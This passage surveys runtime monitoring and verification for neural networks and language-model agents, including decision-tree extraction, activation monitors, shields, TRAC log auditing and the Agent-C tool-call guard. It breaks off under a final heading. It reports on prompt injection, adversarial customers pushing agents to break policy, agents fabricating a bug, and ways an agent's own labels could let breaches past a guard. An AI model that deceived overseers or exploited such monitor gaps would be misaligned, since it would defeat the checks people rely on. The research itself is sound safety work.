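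1. The network plays several games, and the algorithm records the states that come up. In later rounds, the latest tree plays instead, so that the data include the situations its own mistakes lead to.
2. The algorithm labels each state with the action that the network would take there.
3. It adds these examples to those from earlier rounds and draws a sample in which states where a mistake is costly appear more often.
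4. It fits a decision tree to the sample.
5. After a set number of rounds, it keeps the best tree.

The weight of a state s in the third step is

`V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)`

where V(s) is the reward the network can expect from s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the reward it can expect if it first takes action a. In the video game Pong, a player moves a paddle to return a ball. While the ball is far away, the best move might lead to an expected score of 10 and the worst to 9.9, which gives a weight of 0.1. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the worst move might lead to 9, so the weight is 1 and the state appears ten times as often. For perfect play in Atari Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes, while an older method that treats all mistakes alike needed 7,967.

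Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on several standard tasks, including cart-pole, where the policy must keep a pole upright on a moving cart, and half-cheetah, where it controls a simulated running robot.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score | Proof about the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | How far the inputs can change without changing the action, at five states |
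| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | After a repair, the paddle never misses |
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 | 200 | 200 | The pole stays up for ten steps, in a linear approximation |
| Half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | None |

The proof for simplified Pong covers games of any length. If every ball that starts in the upper half of the screen returns there within 40 steps, the same argument applies again, so the paddle never misses. A decision tree divides the possible states into regions with a fixed action in each, so a standard solver was able to search all 40-step games for a miss in less than five seconds.

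The first search found a miss. The tree had a perfect score over 50 test games, but when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and fail to reach it. Bastani and colleagues found the faulty decision, added one node to the top of the tree to correct it, and proved that the new tree never loses. (Making the paddle slightly longer also worked.)

Trees are also faster to analyse. For each of the five Atari Pong states, the robustness calculation took under three seconds. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for a comparable network on four of the states, and ran for an hour on the fifth without an answer.

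The cart-pole tree has three nodes, so it is a single yes-or-no test that anyone can read. The Atari Pong tree has 769 nodes, but any one move depends on at most 16 tests. A person can therefore see why the tree made a particular move, but few people could keep all the nodes in mind and predict how the tree will play. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly calls VIPER's trees explainable, but not interpretable once they are deep.

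Later work has tried to improve on VIPER. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends it to settings with several agents, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees don't offer the best trade-off between size and performance. Smaller trees would be easier to read, but the half-cheetah example suggests that the required tree size can rise steeply with task difficulty.

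### Automata from recurrent networks

VIPER's trees choose an action from the current state alone. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers as its memory. Its readable counterpart is a finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them on each symbol. For example, an automaton that recognises strings without three zeros in a row needs only four states. Three of them record whether the string so far ends in no zeros, one zero or two zeros, and the fourth is for strings that have already failed.

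Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, extract such automata from networks that accept or reject strings. They use L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an unknown automaton by asking whether particular strings belong and whether its current guess is right. A network can answer the first kind of question directly. For the second, Weiss and colleagues build another rough automaton from the network's memory and compare the two:

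1. L* queries the network about many strings and proposes an automaton.
2. The method divides the network's possible memory contents into a few groups and treats each group as one state of the rough automaton.
3. It explores both automata in parallel until they conflict, and runs the strings in question through the network.
4. If the network contradicts the proposed automaton, L* uses that string to improve its proposal. Otherwise the grouping was too coarse, so the method splits a group in two and compares again.
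5. The process ends when the two automata agree or time runs out.

Agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that either matches the network, because both may be wrong in the same way. In one experiment, the method stopped at a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

The method usually did much better on simple languages. It recovered the correct automaton for each of seven standard test languages in under two seconds. Weiss and colleagues also trained 54 networks on randomly generated automata, and for 36 of them the method recovered exactly the training language. For networks trained on random automata with ten states and three letters, the extracted automata agreed with the network on at least 99.8% of random strings on average, even for strings of 1,000 letters.

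They then trained networks to recognise balanced brackets. No finite automaton can do this for every depth of nesting, because it would have to count without limit. The automaton extracted from one network handled brackets nested up to eight deep and agreed with the network on 99.98% of the training strings. The method also found an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted, although the network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly.

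The hardest case was a network trained to recognise simple email addresses, which scored perfectly on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found strings with no @ sign that the network accepted. After 400 seconds, it had still not produced a usable automaton. Its last complete proposal had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network had learned something too complicated for any small automaton to represent.

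These networks read alphabets of at most 38 characters, while a language model has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens and far more complicated behaviour. An extraction method that fails on email addresses is far from able to produce a readable automaton for a language model.

### What a readable copy explains

The main objection to extraction is that a readable copy explains its own behaviour rather than the original's. In simplified Pong, for example, the tree missed balls near the edge of the screen, but the network did not miss them. Anyone using the tree to explain the network would have predicted a fault that the network didn't have. The network may also have faults that the tree lacks, and Bastani and colleagues say they have no way of knowing.

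An extracted program can agree with the original network on most inputs and still fail to capture its behaviour. When Weiss and colleagues looked for counterexamples by random sampling instead of their own method, they got an automaton that could follow brackets only two deep, yet it agreed with the network on 87% of the training strings. VIPER's results are even harder to interpret as evidence of fidelity because they compare scores, and two players can both get 21 points with quite different moves.

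The objection does not apply to individual counterexamples. The method of Weiss and colleagues runs a string, such as an address without an @ sign, through the network itself before reporting that the network accepts it. In that case the extracted automaton was useless as an explanation, but the search for it uncovered real mistakes in the network.

Another reply is to run the tree instead of the network. If the tree controls the paddle, the proof and the explanation apply to the running system, and the network was used only to train it. Bastani and colleagues intend their trees for this use. At least for small games, doing so also partly supports Tegmark and Omohundro's expectation that ordinary code can run what a network has learned just as well.

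Extracting a tree has greater drawbacks on harder tasks. In half-cheetah, the tree scored about 4% less than the network. Many engineers would accept that loss in return for a proof, but Bastani and colleagues report no proof about this tree, and with 9,757 nodes it is hardly readable.

A copy can also share its teacher's weaknesses. In a version of cart-pole that rewarded only keeping the pole up, the tree scored perfectly, but neither it nor the network was stable. A stable controller brings the pole back to upright after a small push. To get a tree they could prove stable, Bastani and colleagues had to use a classical controller as the teacher instead of the network.

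Replacing the network is also harder when the inputs are images. The Atari Pong network read the screen, but the tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle. A short program can extract these in a game. On a street, the tree would need inputs such as the positions of pedestrians. A learned component would have to supply them, and the proof would depend on that component's accuracy.

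### Querying the original computation

Another way to avoid making a copy is to record the original program's computation in a form that another program can search. *Trace README* (John Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth, 2020) describes Trace, a Python library for this purpose. For every value a program computes, Trace gives access to the value, the expression that produced it and the values used in that expression.

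His main example is a program that calculates 3 factorial (3 × 2 × 1). Starting from the answer, 6, another program can step back to the multiplication 3 × 2, and from there to the part of the run that produced the 2. Trace represents each repetition as a copy of the same block with a different input, and computes a value only when it is needed, so the full record takes little more memory than the program. A user can also test causes by making a copy with a changed input and seeing which results change.

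Wentworth built Trace for his own research and warned that it was new and awkward to use. Besides the factorial program, the document demonstrates Trace on a circuit that adds two binary digits. It also suggests larger uses, such as testing new inference algorithms or representing an AI's model of the world, but gives no examples.

The factorial program is easy to question because its variables have names and a person knows what each one means. Trace could in principle represent a neural network's computation in the same way, but stepping back from the output would lead to long sums of unnamed numbers. Each step would be correct, though no number would be labelled with a concept a person recognizes, such as "pedestrian".

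## Monitoring perception networks and their internal activations

The unnamed numbers that a network's units output, called activations, may still carry information that a monitor can use. A self-driving car's specification needs propositions such as `pedestrian`, which nobody can define in terms of pixels, so researchers have looked for substitutes in the network's activations and final results. Some substitutes indicate only that the network has reacted to an image in an unfamiliar way. Others are supposed to represent human concepts, such as "has wheels".

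### Unfamiliar activation patterns

Each image switches some of a network's ReLU units on and leaves the rest off. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, build a monitor from these on–off patterns:

1. After training, they run the training images through the network again and record the patterns in one layer near the output.
2. For each class, they store the patterns of the images that the network labelled correctly.
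3. They add every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most γ units.
4. In use, the network labels a new image, and the monitor looks for the image's pattern in the set for that label. If the pattern isn't there, the monitor raises a warning.

Suppose a layer has three units and every stop sign in the training data produced the pattern 001. With γ = 0, the monitor accepts only 001 for stop signs. With γ = 1, it also accepts 101, 011 and 000.

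One of their test networks reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and the monitor watches 40 of its units. The network mislabels 119 of every 10,000 validation images. The percentages that Cheng and colleagues report give these counts per 10,000 images:

| γ | Warnings | On mislabelled images | On correctly labelled images | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 684 | 69% |
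| 1 | 201 | 44 | 157 | 37% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 41 | 16% |

With a larger γ, the monitor raises fewer warnings but misses more errors. Even with γ = 2, it would raise a false alarm about every eight seconds on a camera that takes 30 images a second. A second network, which reads German traffic signs, shows a similar trade-off. In its monitor for stop signs, raising γ from 0 to 3 reduced the share of images with a warning from 33% to 5% and increased the share of warnings that pointed to real errors from 10% to 55%. Cheng and colleagues recommend using validation images to choose γ, and these rates also come from validation images, so the monitor may do worse on new ones.

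Unlike `pedestrian`, the proposition `familiar` has an exact definition, and code can evaluate it without error. Cheng and colleagues treat familiarity as a safety property, in effect `G familiar`. They point out that every reported violation is genuine, because the pattern is missing from the stored set, and they expect this to make the monitor easier to certify.

But the guarantee covers only whether the pattern is familiar. With γ = 1, the network correctly labelled 157 of the 201 digits that triggered a warning. An oddly slanted 4 may produce a new pattern and still get the right label. Another 75 of the 119 mislabelled digits triggered no warning because their patterns were familiar. The patterns don't record how strongly each unit responds, so a badly written 4 can switch on the same units as the 9s in the training data.

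Later monitors use more of the information in a network's activations. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes one type, which stores the lowest and highest value that each unit reached in training. Another type counts how many units fall outside their usual bounds. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), an overview of such methods, states that they do not settle which layer to monitor or what to do about wrong predictions on ordinary inputs.

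### Detecting shifted inputs

If unfamiliar patterns become frequent, the network's input data may have changed, which is called a distribution shift. This can happen when a hospital buys a new scanner or a car drives into fog. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) proposes using shift detectors for runtime verification. A monitor can't check directly whether a diagnosis is correct, so it would check a surrogate, a measurable stand-in for the requirement.

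The paper's example is a system that diagnoses heart disease from heart traces, ultrasound images and patient records. The system must be about as accurate as a trained clinician. The surrogate is that its inputs resemble the training data. If they don't, a clinician makes the diagnosis. The paper presents a design and reports no experiments of its own.

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues argue that a monitor is easier to test than the network, because developers can alter some images and check that the detector flags them. But this test shows only that the detector notices altered images. To justify the surrogate, the developers would also need to know that diagnoses are worse on the flagged images than on the others.

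A monitor should detect input shifts that harm accuracy, but a shift may not do so. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) reports experiments on income and hospital-readmission data in which the inputs changed without such harm. A detector that responds to any change would raise a false alarm in these cases.

Many detectors also need a group of inputs to produce a result. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) tests such detectors on overhead images of the ground. One rarely detected a shift from a small group of images and did better with larger groups, but its performance also depended on the network and the type of shift. The resulting proposition describes a series of recent images, so it may become true too late to help with the current one.

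Detectors can work very well when their designers know which shifts to expect. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) tests a detector in a flight simulator, where an aircraft must follow the centreline of a runway. The detector runs two statistical monitors at once to distinguish a degraded sensor from a new environment. It identified the correct shift in every scenario and raised no false alarms, but a simulated runway with a few prepared shifts is a fairly easy test.

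In *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation, and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2026) use the output of a detector of shifted images to estimate a network's accuracy in use. If the output suggests that 20% of images are shifted, and the network is right on 95% of ordinary images and 60% of shifted ones, its estimated accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60%, or 88%. They tested the method on five datasets with simulated shifts. The estimate depends on the accuracy figure for shifted images, which may be wrong for a kind of shift that nobody tested.

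Monitors can also track the risk of error itself. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, propose a test that reports when this risk exceeds a set bound while controlling the false-alarm rate. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses an additional predictor to detect rising risk sooner. This helps if the predictor is accurate, but with a poor one, the non-adaptive version of the method can be slower than the standard approach. Measuring errors directly is the better option where correct answers eventually arrive, as they do for many medical diagnoses but seldom for a car on the road.

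### Temporal contracts on a detector's outputs

Real pedestrians don't vanish and reappear between one camera frame and the next. A temporal rule can therefore check whether a detector's outputs are consistent over time. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, test such a rule on YOLOv4, a network that finds objects in images and gives each detection a confidence score. If the network classifies an object as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead, its confidence must be above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames while the object stays in that area. In STL with an added operator for proportions, this is roughly

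`G(pedestrian_within_30m → Prop₀.₉(confidence > 0.8))`

The evaluation used 200 scenarios in a driving simulator. The monitor raised no alarms in 100 ordinary ones, so its false-alarm rate under those conditions is probably below 3.6%. The other 100 scenarios had rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The network failed in 31 of these, and the monitor detected 29 of the failures. It used less than 0.1% of the network's computing time.

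Yang and Wang counted failures by checking the network's output against the same STL property that the monitor uses, so the 94% detection rate measures how well the monitor applies its rule more than how many dangers it catches. In one detected failure, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian and the network's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames. The network kept detecting her, and a car with a second to spare before it has to brake could ignore the drop. Yang and Wang also report false alarms only for the ordinary scenarios. They don't report the figure that matters most for a car in bad weather, the number of alarms in the 69 difficult runs where the network met the requirement.

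In both missed failures, the network labelled the pedestrian as a different object, such as a statue, with high confidence. The rule covers only objects classified as pedestrians, and the labelling function for `pedestrian` was the same network that the monitor was supposed to check, so the wrong label satisfied the rule.

Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and suggest adding a rule that the network must never label a true pedestrian as a statue. That works in a simulator, but a car on a real street would need another source for `true_pedestrian`, such as a second sensor, which would have its own errors. The existing rule can catch cases where the network loses a pedestrian it had already detected, as happened in a scenario with severe glare, but not cases where it never detects the pedestrian at all.

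### Concepts as directions

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, try to read human concepts from a network's activations. They write specifications such as

`predict(truck) → wheels > ears`

If the classifier labels an image "truck", the concept "wheels" must be stronger in it than the concept "ears". To define these strengths, they use CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns either an image or a piece of text into a list of 512 numbers, which defines a direction in a space with 512 dimensions. Its training makes the directions for an image and its caption as similar as possible. The method has three steps:

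1. They write several captions that mention a concept, such as "a photo of a metallic object", and average CLIP's lists for them. The average, q, gives the concept's direction.
2. They run training images through both the classifier and CLIP, and fit a linear formula, `Mw + d`, that predicts CLIP's list for an image from the classifier's activations w.
3. They measure the strength of a concept in an image by the cosine of the angle between `Mw + d` and q. It is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

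The tested classifier sorts photographs into ten classes with 96.7% accuracy. A solver could check each specification in seconds because both the classifier's last layer and the comparison between two concepts reduce to linear inequalities. The proof starts from the activations near the output, so it doesn't have to cover the layers that process the pixels.

Mangal and colleagues first tested the specifications on boxes that contained the activations of every image the classifier labelled "truck" or "car", and then divided the images into 21 narrower boxes. The violations were smaller in the narrower boxes, but every specification held completely in only three of them, each containing a single point. They suspect that many violations came from points in the boxes that don't correspond to real images.

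Even a successful proof would be about `wheels` as the captions and the fitted formula define it, and Mangal and colleagues state that their verification is sound only relative to that definition. If the direction for "wheels" tracked something else, the solver's proof would still be correct, but it would prove a different claim from the one the engineer wanted.

To check the definitions, they measured how often test images of a class satisfied the expected comparisons, such as stronger "wheels" than "wings" in images of trucks. The rates were high for most concepts. But this check uses the class of each image, not whether wheels are visible in it. A direction that responded to trucks in general would also pass, and it would then indicate visible wheels on a truck whose wheels are behind a wall. The dataset labels the wheels in each photograph, so a stricter test is possible.

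A monitor that takes its propositions from a classifier's activations can also confirm the classifier's mistakes. In one example, the classifier labelled a photograph of a plane "ship", while CLIP labelled it correctly. When Mangal and colleagues translated the classifier's activations into CLIP's space and chose the closest label there, the result was again "ship". A monitor using that result would have confirmed the wrong label, though the result could help an engineer investigate the mistake.

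### Reading words from a language model

Language models have activations too, and Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, associate words with them. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in a layer's activations affects what the model is likely to write at that point or later. They average these effects over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J for each layer. For an activation h, the lens computes

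`softmax(W · norm(J h))`

where W is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final activations into word scores, `norm` rescales the numbers, and `softmax` turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-ranked words are those that the activation tends to make the model write, even if it doesn't write them this time. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

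Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether some of these representations affect behaviour. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles when asked, then gave it 27 transcripts in which an agent had fabricated a software bug. Without being asked to reflect, the trained model reported on the work more honestly, and its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the trained model's honesty depended on those directions.

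A readout could in principle serve as a proposition. A prompt injection is text planted in an agent's input to take control of it, and the lens has shown the words "prompt" and "injection" when a model read suspicious search results. The shop could define `injection` as true if that word is among the lens's top five at some layer, and require

`G(injection → (¬ship W approved))`

so that the agent ships nothing after such a readout until a person approves. The shop would have to choose the layers and the cutoff, and then measure how often the proposition is wrong. At an online pharmacy, `injection` might hold whenever a customer orders insulin. The lens also lists words without the relations between them, so "customer", "agent" and "lie" wouldn't reveal who had lied to whom.

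Gurnee and colleagues suggest using the lens to flag transcripts for review, but don't claim it is sufficient for monitoring. They can't interpret some readouts, and a well-practised harmful behaviour might not involve the representations the lens can read.

Among these designs, only the activation-pattern monitor combines internal features, a rule over time and measured error rates, but its proposition means little more than that an activation pattern has been seen before. Mangal and colleagues use formulas without temporal operators and leave runtime checks to future work. Yang and Wang use temporal operators, but their propositions come from the network's outputs.

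Error rates for a concept such as `wheels` would measure how well it matched human labels on the tested images, but not whether it would still match them on new ones. Suppose the direction for `wheels` partly responds to tarmac, because most trucks in the training photographs stand on roads. Test photographs from the same source would also mostly show trucks on roads, so they wouldn't reveal the problem. The labelling function could then be wrong about many trucks on snow-covered roads.

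A monitor could treat `wheels` as unknown whenever the network's activation pattern is unfamiliar. This would replace some wrong labels with unknowns, which a monitor designed for imperfect information can handle. But it would help only if the snow also produced unfamiliar patterns, and with γ = 1 on the handwritten digits, 63% of the network's errors occurred with familiar patterns.

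## Experiments that check or block an agent's actions

An agent that acts through software issues each action as a named command with explicit arguments, whereas a car's software has to identify what is in front of it from camera images. A program can read the agent's command and block it before it runs. Researchers have tested this in controlled experiments, first with small reinforcement-learning agents and later with language models that call tools.

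### Shields for agents that learn by trial and error

An agent that learns by trial and error normally finds out that an action is dangerous by taking it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018) prevent this with a shield that works during and after training. They compute the shield from a simplified model of the environment and a safety property written in linear temporal logic (LTL).

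In one example, simplified here, an agent operates the inlet valve of a water tank and tries to save energy. The tank must always hold more than 0 and less than 100 litres. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each setting for at least three seconds. In the model, an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and users draw off 0 to 1.

The computation treats the environment as an opponent in a game. It starts with an unsafe set of states that already break the rule, such as an empty tank. It then repeatedly adds every state from which the opponent can force the agent into the unsafe set, until there are none left to add. In each remaining state, at least one valve setting is certain to lead to another safe state, and the shield permits only such settings.

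For the tank, this gives four limits. Once the agent opens the valve, it must keep it open for three seconds, in which the level may rise by 6 litres, so the shield allows opening only below 94 litres. Closing the valve may lower the level by 3 litres, so the shield allows closing only above 3 litres. An open valve must close once the level reaches 98 litres, and a closed one must open when the level falls to 1 litre. Between these limits, the agent can experiment freely.

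A shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions before each choice, or check the chosen action and replace it if necessary. Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in a grid world, a driving task, the water tank and the video game Pac-Man. The shielded agents avoided breaches that the unshielded agents committed while exploring, and they generally learned at least as fast.

The guarantee holds only while the real tank behaves like the model. If a burst pipe drains 3 litres a second, the shield may still allow the agent to close the valve at 5 litres. The tank will then be empty in under two seconds, but the valve can't reopen until the third second.

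A shield can enforce some rules on a shop's language-model agent without a model of everything a customer might write, which nobody has. The tank's shield needs a model mainly because neither valve setting is always safe. Under the shipping rule, the agent can always comply by not shipping, so the shield needs to check only whether payment has arrived. A rule that paid orders must ship within three days is harder to enforce, because doing nothing eventually breaks it and the warehouse may be out of kettles. Most rules in the experiments with language models are of the easier kind, which the agent can always obey by doing nothing.

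### One model as judge, or a model with logic

Alamdari and colleagues compared two ways of finding rule breaches in an agent's log. In the first, a language model reads the log and the rules and reports the breaches. In the second, a language model only labels each step with propositions, and TRAC works out from the labels which rules the agent broke. They used the version of TRAC that resets after each definite verdict.

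The logs came from three text environments. In Trucks, a logistics puzzle from a planning competition, the agent delivers 20 packages under 27 rules, such as delivering package 2 before package 1. In TextWorld, a cooking game, the agent must follow four rules. For example, it may take the knife only if it chops, slices or dices something within the next four steps. In ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory, the agent must follow five rules, one of which is to measure a substance's temperature before putting it in a box. Agents based on several language models attempted the tasks with the rules in their instructions, and each auditing method was scored over 40 runs.

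The score was F1, which combines the share of a method's reported verdicts that are right with the share of actual verdicts that it reports. TRAC with a language model as labeller scored highest in all three environments. Even Qwen 2.5 7B, the smallest model tested, scored higher as TRAC's labeller than the largest models did as judges.

Some judges also received worked examples of compliance and violation for each rule, and some received the true propositions for every step as well. The true propositions didn't reliably improve their scores. Even with this perfect labelling function, the judges still made mistakes about the order of events.

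Label accuracy varied by domain. In ScienceWorld, every labeller was right 98% or 99% of the time. In Trucks, all six labellers, from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen to Gemini 2.5 Pro, were right 77% to 79% of the time. Since models of such different ability made mistakes at about the same rate, the cause is probably in the task. For instance, the text a labeller receives may not contain enough information to determine whether a proposition is true. TRAC outperformed the judges in Trucks even with more than a fifth of its labels wrong, so the judges must have done badly there.

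Two features of the design favoured TRAC. A judge had to check every rule at every step in a single answer, while the labeller answered narrower questions about one action at a time. The correct verdicts also came from TRAC itself, run with perfect labels, so its conventions determined which answers counted as correct. For example, if a rule says the agent may load package 5 at most once, TRAC reports a violation at the second loading and then resets, so it would treat a third loading as the first. A judge that also reported the third loading would be marked down for a sensible answer. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

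### Events a thousand steps apart

Alamdari and colleagues also gave language models a simpler task without these complications. Each step of an artificial log describes a random event, such as a red oval with the number 19 beside a deer. The model reads the whole log and decides whether it satisfies a rule. Half of the logs do, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Because the events are random, a model can't rely on knowledge of the world, such as what usually follows an invoice.

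The simple rule requires one event and, at some later step, another:

`F(fox ∧ X F red)`

The complex rule has the form of a branching tree and accepts any of 16 sequences of events. The experimenters varied three things:

| What varied | Simple rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the events, from 1 to 1,000 steps | Smaller models got worse from about 10 steps and fell almost to chance; frontier models stayed accurate | Frontier models got worse with distance; smaller models fell to chance |
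| Number of rules, from 1 to 20 | Smaller models got notably worse | Frontier models got worse too |
| Number of objects described in each step | Smaller models got worse; frontier models stayed accurate | Frontier models got worse too |

The experiment did not include TRAC, because TRAC makes no mistakes on such rules when the labels are correct. The amount of computation it does at each step also doesn't depend on how long ago the fox appeared, since the formula already records that the fox appeared.

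The results don't fully isolate each cause. Logs with a longer distance between events were also longer overall. In the tests with several complex rules, the distance between events changed along with the number of rules, from about 23 steps with one rule to 117 with five and 40 with twenty. The general decline is clear, but these tests don't show how much each added rule contributes.

To check whether the judges had misunderstood the rules, the experimenters stated seven kinds of rule in casual English, in precise English, and in precise English with the LTL formula. None of these versions helped reliably across models and rules.

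These experiments used GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.3 70B. All date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so the results don't show how well newer models would judge. The frontier models' success with the simple rule suggests that stronger models can handle longer logs and harder rules, so newer models can probably judge some cases that these models got wrong.

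The models also had no tools. A judge that can run code could write a short program to check the order of events, which would make it a labeller with a monitor. Alamdari and colleagues list monitors written by language models as future work. Even if judges have tools, it may still be best to have a program do the counting, whether a person or a model writes it.

### Stepping in before a predicted breach

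A third set of experiments tested whether a monitor can prevent breaches by predicting them. Before each action, the monitor samples several possible continuations of the next three steps and runs TRAC on each. If the share that ends in a breach reaches a set threshold, the monitor intervenes in one of three ways:

- Resampling: the agent generates five candidate outputs, and the monitor picks the one with the fewest predicted breaches.
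- Reminding: the monitor adds what remains of the endangered rule to the prompt, in English, and tells the agent to comply with it.
- Switching: a second copy of the same model chooses the action. Its instructions contain the rules but not the task.

Each method had 40 runs per environment, using a smaller, five-package version of Trucks and a paint-mixing task in ScienceWorld. For every combination of model and environment, at least one of the three interventions reduced the breach rate, and task scores didn't fall significantly.

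"At least one" is a low standard, because a company has to choose its intervention before it knows which one works. Alamdari and colleagues also chose models weak enough to break the rules fairly often, so a stronger agent would have less to gain. None of the three interventions guarantees compliance. All five candidates may break a rule, and an agent can ignore a reminder just as it ignored the original instruction.

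The prediction is also limited because the sampled continuations contain the model's next outputs but no new inputs from the environment. In the shop, the monitor would have to predict whether the agent will ship a kettle before the payment service returns "pending" or "confirmed". A simple gate on the shipping tool can wait for the actual reply.

### Checking each tool call as the model writes it

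AgentSpec, a system by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, checks an agent's tool calls against rules before they run. Each rule names a trigger (such as a call to a refund tool), the conditions to test, and what to do if they hold. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter design, Agent-C, and compare it with AgentSpec.

Agent-C has its own language for rules about tool calls. One rule for a shop requires the agent to look up the customer by email before it retrieves an order's details. The lookup must succeed, and the customer it returns must own that order. The rule therefore refers to the arguments of one call, the result of another and a fact from the shop's database. A single LTL proposition such as `authenticated` would not connect the customer with the order.

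When the model proposes a call, Agent-C works as follows:

1. It reads the relevant facts from the database.
2. It adds the proposed call to the record of the run and translates the record and the rules into logical formulas.
3. An automatic solver determines whether the run could still continue in some way that satisfies every rule.
4. If it could, the tool runs. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call and the model tries again.

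With an open-weight model, Agent-C can back up to an earlier point in the text of the call and generate from there. It has to prompt closed models again, because the companies that sell access to them don't expose the probabilities needed for backing up. In a test with Qwen3-8B, backing up took up to 40% fewer input tokens than prompting again and raised task success by 3 to 6 percentage points.

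Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, which simulates 115 customer-service tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline. Another language model plays the customer. They also tested DynaGuard, a language model trained to judge whether behaviour follows a policy written in English. "Success" in the table means the agent completed the task without breaking the policy.

| Agent | Guard | Shop: obeyed policy | Shop: success | Airline: obeyed policy | Airline: success |
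|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | None | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% |
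| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% |

Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 broke the airline's policy in about 30% of runs, even though the rules were in their instructions. Both models are newer than any in the experiments by Alamdari and colleagues, but here they were acting rather than judging, so the result doesn't show how well they would audit a log.

The 100% figures are expected, because the check after each run applies the same rules that Agent-C enforced during it, and any other result would have meant a bug. The success rates are more informative, since a strict guard could easily have made the agents useless, as DynaGuard nearly did in the shop. Agent-C raised success in most cases because a blocked call gave the agent another chance to do the task properly.

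AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C on the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B. The Agent-C team wrote the AgentSpec rules for this comparison, and AgentSpec's developers might have got better results with their own system.

The guards also slowed tasks down. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took an average of 333 seconds without a guard, 409 with AgentSpec, 480 with Agent-C and 494 with DynaGuard.

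In another test, the simulated customer tried to make the agent break the policy, for instance by demanding a refund to an account other than the one used to pay. The test had 17 such tasks for the shop and 17 for the airline. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the harmful goal in 5 of the shop tasks, and with Agent-C it completed none.

### What Agent-C's proof assumes

Kamath and colleagues prove that a compliant run stays compliant after any call Agent-C approves, where a run is compliant if some continuation of it satisfies the rules. For example, under a rule that every opened file must later be closed, the agent may open a file because it could still close it. If the agent then tries to finish without closing the file, Agent-C ends the run with an error, but the file stays open.

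The proof also assumes that nothing else changes the database between the check and the action. In a real shop, a colleague might cancel the order in that interval.

A more serious assumption is that the agent will record the customer's consent correctly. The airline's agent must get explicit confirmation before some actions, but customers give it in conversation, so it doesn't appear in a database. Kamath and colleagues therefore gave the agent an extra tool, `action_confirmed`, which records that the customer has agreed. If the agent calls this tool after the customer writes "let me think about it", Agent-C will see a recorded confirmation and approve the action. The labelling function for consent is the same model that Agent-C is supposed to check. The same weakness let a pedestrian labelled as a statue past the monitor on a car's detector.

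### Enforcing rules that the agent hasn't read

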